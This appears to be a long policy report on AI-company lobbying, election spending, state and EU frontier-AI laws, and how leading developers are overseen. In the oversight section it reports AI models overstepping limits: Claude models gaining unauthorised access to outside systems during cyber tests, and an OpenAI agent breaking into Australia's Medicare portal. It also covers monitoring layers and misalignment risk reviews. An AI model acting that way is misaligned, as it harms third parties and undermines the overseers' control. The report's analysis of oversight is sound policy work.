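The older technology companies spend more, but Meta's spending has levelled off. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). In the second quarter, Google's parent company Alphabet spent $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000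 per Day* (2026).

These totals vary by source. *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* gives only $3.57 million for Google in that second quarter. Project On Government Oversight's percentages imply about $6.1 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, while Issue One's figures for the three add up to $4.4 million. The sources may count subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms differently, so following a trend within one source is safer than comparing sources.

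The AI industry still spends less on lobbying than drug makers do. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying disclosures, counted more than $380 million from the pharmaceutical and health products industry in 2024. But Meta alone spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*). Only part of that concerned AI, because Meta also lobbies on privacy, trade and children's safety.

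The AI developers could afford to spend far more on lobbying. Anthropic spent a company record of $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 0.01% of its sales in the following quarter. Lobbying has grown while the market has become less concentrated, as Cowgill and colleagues' model predicts for a fast-expanding market. But companies also have much more to lobby about, with at least 99 AI bills before Congress, and the spending totals can't separate the two explanations.

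Adding the companies' spending together also hides their disagreements. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants looser ones, so some of the $7.5 million paid for lobbying on opposite sides of the same issue.

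AI companies can also reach officials without lobbyists. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, points out that the heads of Meta and Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

### Two camps in the 2026 elections

Most of the election money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates directly. The best-known, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace the states' AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. (Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, calls such groups OpenAI-backed, but the Brockmans' donation was personal.)

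Anthropic provided much of the other side's money. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours binding safety rules, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. By November it had given $40 million. That money would have paid for five years of lobbying at Anthropic's second-quarter rate.

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections. Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The second total also includes groups funded by teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors. An AI safety advocate was clearly wrong about the elections in telling Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

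The two camps fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where one candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million in support (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*).

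Leading the Future got the result it wanted, though its opponents had more money. The race is weak evidence of how much the advertisements mattered, because the field was crowded and Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, had strengths unrelated to AI.

Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered in November, all of which it lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, the South Carolina Senate race. Leading the Future's wins came mostly in safe seats. Hashim also writes that the safety groups "won big", but this is true only of the Democrats they backed. The Anthropic-funded network also backed Republicans, most of whom lost.

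That split is good evidence that party mattered more than AI money. The same donors, with much the same message, won or lost depending on which party they backed, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. All six targets of another group that attacks the industry's allies lost, but most targets of such groups were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

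Election spending that does not change a result can still influence legislators if they fear being targeted next. Bores warned before the primary that the attacks would discourage others from regulating AI. Hashim expects this fear to fade after November. He thinks Congress will probably pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing of the most powerful models, although President Trump would still have to sign it. If it becomes law, the industry's election spending will have achieved very little at the federal level.

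### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and legislators later narrowed it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to guard against catastrophic misuse, be able to shut a model down, and certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules even if no harm had followed.

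Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only with changes. It asked legislators to drop the new agency, punish companies for actual catastrophes and allow much less enforcement beforehand. In August, legislators removed the agency and the perjury clause, and limited most penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Wiener publicly said that several amendments came from Anthropic, which is unusually direct evidence that a particular company changed a bill.

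After the changes, Amodei told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected in his veto message that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which, taken literally, is an argument for regulating more companies.

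Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report put more weight on transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down a model. One draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

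Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed it, partly because it made leading developers' voluntary practices mandatory. Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study had worried about laws that do this. Established developers can comply cheaply, but SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep new companies out.

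### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Technology trade groups opposed it. In November, Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53. The AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote that her proposal "guts" the act. The version she and the legislature agreed on dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But it was stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and it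 sets up an office to oversee developers.

The industry got much of what it wanted, but lobbying isn't the only explanation. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in the same month, and a law that resembled California's was easier to defend as part of a common standard. Hochul may also have preferred one set of rules for companies that operate in both states. Wiener credited Anthropic with some of the changes to SB 1047, so it is clear who asked for those, but Hochul isn't known to have made a similar statement.

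### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI lobbied in 2022 against treating such models as inherently high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine published the next year. The European Parliament then proposed specific duties for developers of these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should replace binding rules. The French AI company Mistral had been lobbying for lighter treatment.

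The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must provide certain information about them, with exemptions for some open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies had pressed unsuccessfully for a higher threshold, according to some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees.

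A code of practice then explained how to comply. Nearly a thousand people took part in the drafting, but model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave critics some reason to suspect privileged access. The code came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

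That month, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The companies thus won a delay mainly on the rules that affect businesses using AI. The US government had also been pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules, and the technical standards companies needed were late.

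The table compares the penalties in these laws.

| Measure | Who has the main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million |
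| RAISE Act, after Hochul's changes | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with those sales would be about $2 billion. Both states' laws set much smaller fines than the stricter bills that came before them, which is a clearer sign of weaker rules than the general shift to transparency.

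### Attempts to override state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state rules. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a weaker version, then abandoned the deal less than a day after it became public, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

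After California passed SB 53, a software trade association called on Congress to adopt a single national framework, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported. Another attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

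The argument has since moved to what a federal law should demand in return for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have reportedly worked on another bill, though Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought in October that the senators' bill was far from a deal. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Companies that want no federal safety law have therefore been more successful than those that want to be rid of state laws, because the first group only needs Congress to do nothing.

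### Whether the leaders want to shut out rivals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year later and then asked for protection from state laws. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls the industry's policy promises "fickle". If OpenAI had wanted strict rules in order to exclude rivals, it would probably have kept asking for them.

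Anthropic has been more consistent and attracts more suspicion. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief AI adviser, accused it of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and of harming startups by encouraging state laws. The dispute grew in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau and colleagues. At the end of the month, leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

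In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

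Who would gain from the 75-day wait depends on how the law is drafted. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company must wait after each big improvement, the leader keeps its four-month lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any already in use, only the leader waits, and its lead shrinks to about six weeks. The power to block training matters even more, because an official who applied it harshly to newcomers could preserve the leaders' position for years.

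Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because the large companies write such rules themselves. But Wei and colleagues' definition also covers rules that companies draft, if the result harms the public.

Many startups build on large companies' open-weight models. In 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator and many founders argued against SB 1047 because they feared it would make developers liable for what others did with such models. Developers might then stop releasing them, and exempting small firms from the bill wouldn't help, because a startup could lose its main input even if the bill didn't regulate it.

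The thresholds exempt small firms, which removes the simpler objection that those firms couldn't afford to comply. Suppose compliance with SB 53 costs $5 million a year. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing, a company just above the threshold would pay about 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic at its current size would pay less than 0.01%. Relative to revenue, the burden is heaviest for a medium-sized challenger, but 1% is unlikely to stop a company that can already pay for a frontier training run, whereas a training ban or a long approval process could.

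Defenders of Amodei's plan also point out that it would burden Anthropic itself. This point has some weight, especially since the government could stop Anthropic's own training, but an established company may accept a burden that hurts its competitors more. For example, Anthropic supports chip export controls, which keep chips from its Chinese competitors, though many people with no stake in Anthropic also support the controls on national security grounds.

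People outside company management have asked for similar rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many AI employees own shares, so they could also profit from weaker competition. The support for SB 1047 is more persuasive because the more than 100 current and former employees who backed it in 2024 included some at companies that were lobbying against it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed it and worked for none of these companies.

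Independent support for regulation makes it much less likely that companies invented the danger for profit, but they could still profit from the rules. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 using the example of laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal alcohol on Sundays. A legislator who is persuaded by a bill's independent supporters should still check what the companies put into it.

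Leading the Future maintains that regulation entrenches incumbents, but one of its largest donors is the president of OpenAI, so Amodei's opponents aren't simply small firms fighting large ones either. Smaller companies also lobby for themselves. Oprysko (2026) reports in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that more than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists for AI issues in the first quarter of 2026. Their interests won't always match those of a16z, which invests in both startups and OpenAI.

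If AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, they could violate US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they develop or sell. A bill in Congress would exempt cooperation on safety, so companies could share dangerous test results or pause together without risking a lawsuit. But they could also use their meetings to delay products that customers want, which would benefit them far more than a favourable licensing rule. This risk would be lower if the exemption covered only written agreements that were filed with the antitrust agencies and open to challenge.

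### How much influence the record shows

The evidence of influence is strongest for SB 1047, because the bill's sponsor named the company that had asked for changes. But Anthropic made its amendments a condition for supporting a strict bill, while the companies that wanted no bill got what they wanted when the governor vetoed it. The outcomes of the RAISE Act and the European delays moved towards the industry's position, but governments had other reasons for their decisions. The failure of the proposed ban on state laws is evidence against any general claim that the industry's spending gets it the policies it wants.

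The companies have weakened rules more often than they have used them to exclude rivals, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected. No law traced here requires a small developer to get a licence, and the US laws became less demanding as they moved through the legislature. Amodei's plan could change that if Congress adopted it without clear limits on the power to block training.

Disagreement among the leading companies has probably reduced their influence. When OpenAI told legislators that a rule was unworkable, they could ask Anthropic, which had the technical knowledge to dispute the claim and sometimes did. Three more companies that shared OpenAI's views would have added less to the debate than one that shared Anthropic's. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, legislators would lose that second opinion even if the combined company spent no more on lobbying.

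Researchers could also use these splits to measure influence. They could record which companies opposed each provision in the drafts of many AI bills. If legislators usually drop provisions that all the leading companies oppose but keep those on which the companies disagree, united opposition probably matters. The provisions compared would have to be similar in cost and strictness, since companies are most likely to unite against rules that legislators have good reasons of their own to reject.

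## How leading AI companies are overseen in practice

The US agency that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities can't require a company to submit its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created another voluntary framework, for developers to share advanced models with the government (CGTN, 2026).

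### What each body can compel

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either, but it has far more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

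The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers also cover Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But the office doesn't approve models in advance, so a company can release one before the office has examined it.

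| Body | What it can compel | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Nothing | $10 million a year |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing | About $80 million a year |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not working on enforcement |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports | Existing state offices |
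| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales equaled CAISI's $10 million annual budget about every 80 minutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent the equivalent of three quarters of that budget on federal lobbying in the same quarter. At $200,000 a year per official, the figure assumed earlier for the FAA, CAISI's budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing's delegates alone. The AI processing that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face hack would have cost 4% of CAISI's budget.

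In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the agency would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

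CAISI has had no permanent director since July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months. The head of its parent institute has filled in since then (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in running the agency and that CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

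Critics fear that the White House will soften the agency's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that a company asked for the silence, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. The administration already prefers light regulation, so this looks more like political control than capture, but in either case the public can't see the test results.

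### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the government has since renamed CAISI to match.) The companies include the five largest US developers by computing power. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

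Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
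4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By November the administration hadn't said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

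Under Trump's voluntary AI safety pact, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out. The pact therefore gives the government much less control than the FAA has over Boeing, even though Boeing's own employees also do much of the checking.

| | Boeing | AI companies under the accord |
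|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspectors | Boeing, but since the 2020 act the FAA must approve new delegates | The company |
| Who sees the results | Boeing and the FAA, which can demand more information | The company and its board, with no duty to tell the government |
| Who can stop a release | The FAA, by refusing to certify the design | The company |

The accord's outside auditors are an improvement on Boeing's delegates in that they aren't employees of the company they check. But Gujarat's pollution auditors weren't employees of the plants either, and they often reported illegal pollution as legal when the plants chose and paid them. The accord includes none of the changes that made those auditors more honest.

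California law could still give outside audits some legal force. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety plans, so a company that included an outside audit in its plan and then skipped it could face a fine. That requirement would no longer apply if Congress adopted the White House's proposed national framework, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

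### What outside checks have found

Many of the most detailed public findings concern Anthropic, because it has let METR, an evaluator with no legal power, review its risk reports. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In response, Anthropic prepared changes to its argument, and METR published a second review that took account of them.

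Anthropic's next report, in August, also covered the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, and rated it as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

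Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities lasts only until the company builds a stronger model. The review also showed that the public had less information than the reviewers. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and because of them, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and couldn't check whether it was complete.

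METR's access soon improved. In mid-October, after Amodei had called for evaluators inside companies, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR used it to examine whether Anthropic's models were close to automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The accord has no provision for settling such disagreements between a company and its evaluator, so the company decides by default.

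The UK institute has also published unwelcome results. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the conditions differed from those in which customers would normally use the model. The institute published its report in August, and Anthropic followed in October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

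Outside review can be useful even before the reviewers start work. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

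Some failures have come to light only because a company disclosed them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody outside the company could have known how long the lapse had lasted.

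These findings don't mean that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. A company that lets evaluators in and publishes its mistakes will look worse than an equally careless company that does neither. If customers or legislators punish only the failures they can see, companies have a reason to reveal less.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

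Reporting deadlines in other places wouldn't have helped much. California's 15-day deadline mainly covers incidents that involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't apply to a breach with minor effects. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But those reports go to California and Brussels, and neither rule requires a company to tell the country whose systems its agent entered.

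The delay also suggests a weakness in the accord's first two layers, which depend on managers acting on what their staff find. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously, but could not have made the executives act on them.

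### Access refused, shortened or restricted

In 2023, leading developers agreed at a British summit to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access, according to Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe*. A year later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it with the institute, the company told Time (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Violating AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). The promises weren't binding, so neither the company nor the government had broken any law.

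Access can also come too late to be very useful. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days for testing, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

That experience is relevant to the executive order of June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Trump put off signing it in late May after industry pushback, including from Sacks, and the final order allowed only 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A capability that takes two months to find would probably have been discovered in a 90-day review but not in a 30-day one. The account of the pushback comes from a consultant and doesn't prove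 that lobbying caused the change, though the timing is consistent with it.

Some evaluators have accepted limits on what they can publish in return for access or money. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before METR could publish it. OpenAI also funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, under a contract that prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the launch of the OpenAI model that did best on the benchmark.

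Anthropic had a similar right to veto METR's October review but removed nothing. For the November assessment, it gave up the veto and kept only the right to redact confidential information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

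That reason is plausible, because the assessment dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which competitors would want to know. Better access can therefore make a report harder to check, since evaluators who see more of a company's secrets have more to leave out. A government regulator with a legal right to the evidence, which CAISI lacks, could read the redacted parts without publishing them, as bank supervisors do with confidential information.

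### What difference the small number of companies makes

Because there are so few leading developers, an evaluator can cover most of the US industry with a handful of agreements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents they use internally. By Epoch AI's central estimates, those four had about 90% of the computing power of the five largest US developers. The companies covered by CAISI's first two agreements had 48%. By comparison, covering 90% of an industry of fifty equally sized companies would take 45 agreements.

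A joint assessment also makes a missing company easy to notice when the industry has only a few companies rather than fifty. Musk's company didn't take part in METR's exercise. That doesn't prove it refused, but it gives legislators an obvious reason to ask why it was absent.

The White House was able to gather the leaders of all five developers and Nvidia, and they agreed on a text that day, though probably easily because it wasn't binding. The small size of the group also made agreement easier, but the companies promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they may end up writing their own rules.

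This convenience makes evaluators dependent on the companies they assess, like any auditor with few clients. METR couldn't replace one of its four companies with another of similar importance, so it has a reason to soften its criticism. Its criticism of Anthropic suggests it hasn't been very timid so far, but Anthropic has been unusually willing to accept criticism, and a less tolerant company might have ended the arrangement.

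Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator tests that principle. In late 2025, Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could easily afford to lose Anthropic, but the people in that business group might feel that they depend on Anthropic.

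A shortage of evaluators can also cause trouble, because one evaluator's error could affect every developer that relies on it. The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, and each time a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet.

### Moving between companies and their overseers

Many of the people who check AI companies used to work for them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, previously worked at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Michael Kratsios, one of two White House officials the commerce secretary invited to help manage CAISI, was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

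People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, on condition that he didn't lobby the British government for them.

It is hard to avoid hiring evaluators who have worked at AI companies, since few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models, and these past jobs haven't stopped METR or the UK institute from publishing criticism. The prospect of a future job is more worrying, because a study found that patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. No similar study exists for AI evaluators, and an evaluator's move to a company doesn't by itself show that they favoured it.

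Because the industry is so concentrated, a broad ban on evaluators joining the five leading developers would rule out most of the jobs that need their skills. A bank examiner who can't join one bank, by contrast, can apply to thousands of others. A narrower rule could cover only the companies an official had recently assessed, although at a small agency that might be all of them.

Excluding former AI company employees can also deprive oversight agencies of expertise. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took charge of CAISI and left within a week. According to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which it was fighting with at the time. Whatever the motive, the agency lost a director with first-hand knowledge of frontier models.

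### When authorities forced a change

Regulators have made AI companies change their products, but under laws written for other purposes. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

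The US government took a more drastic step in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction before the end of the month, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. The government could therefore stop a model without a licensing law. But Сизов calls the directive unclear, and CAISI didn't have a central role in the decision. Without published test results, it's difficult to tell whether officials were responding to a danger in the models or to their quarrel with the company.

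Two weeks after the restriction ended, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law requires most to join. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency oversees its work. An AI version would need a law to give it the same powers. Expulsion would also be harder to use, because FINRA has about 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on the industry, while an AI body might have only five large members.

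## Whether a government could punish or lose a leading AI company

Losing one of five leading AI companies would hurt people who had no part in its wrongdoing, and how much would depend on how it was lost. If a government suspends a model, customers lose it that day, although the company keeps its staff, chips and money. Bankruptcy can hurt shareholders while customers keep the service. When the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002, its shareholders lost nearly everything, but its network kept carrying internet traffic. A break-up can disrupt customers even less. Telephones kept working after the US government split up AT&T in 1984. An AI company would be harder to divide, because both halves could have a copy of the model but would have to split the researchers and chips.

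### Savings, debt and the race with China

OpenAI bought back shares from its employees at a valuation of $852 billion in August 2026, according to *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026). By the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, as Basu reported. These valuations partly reflect hopes about the companies' future.

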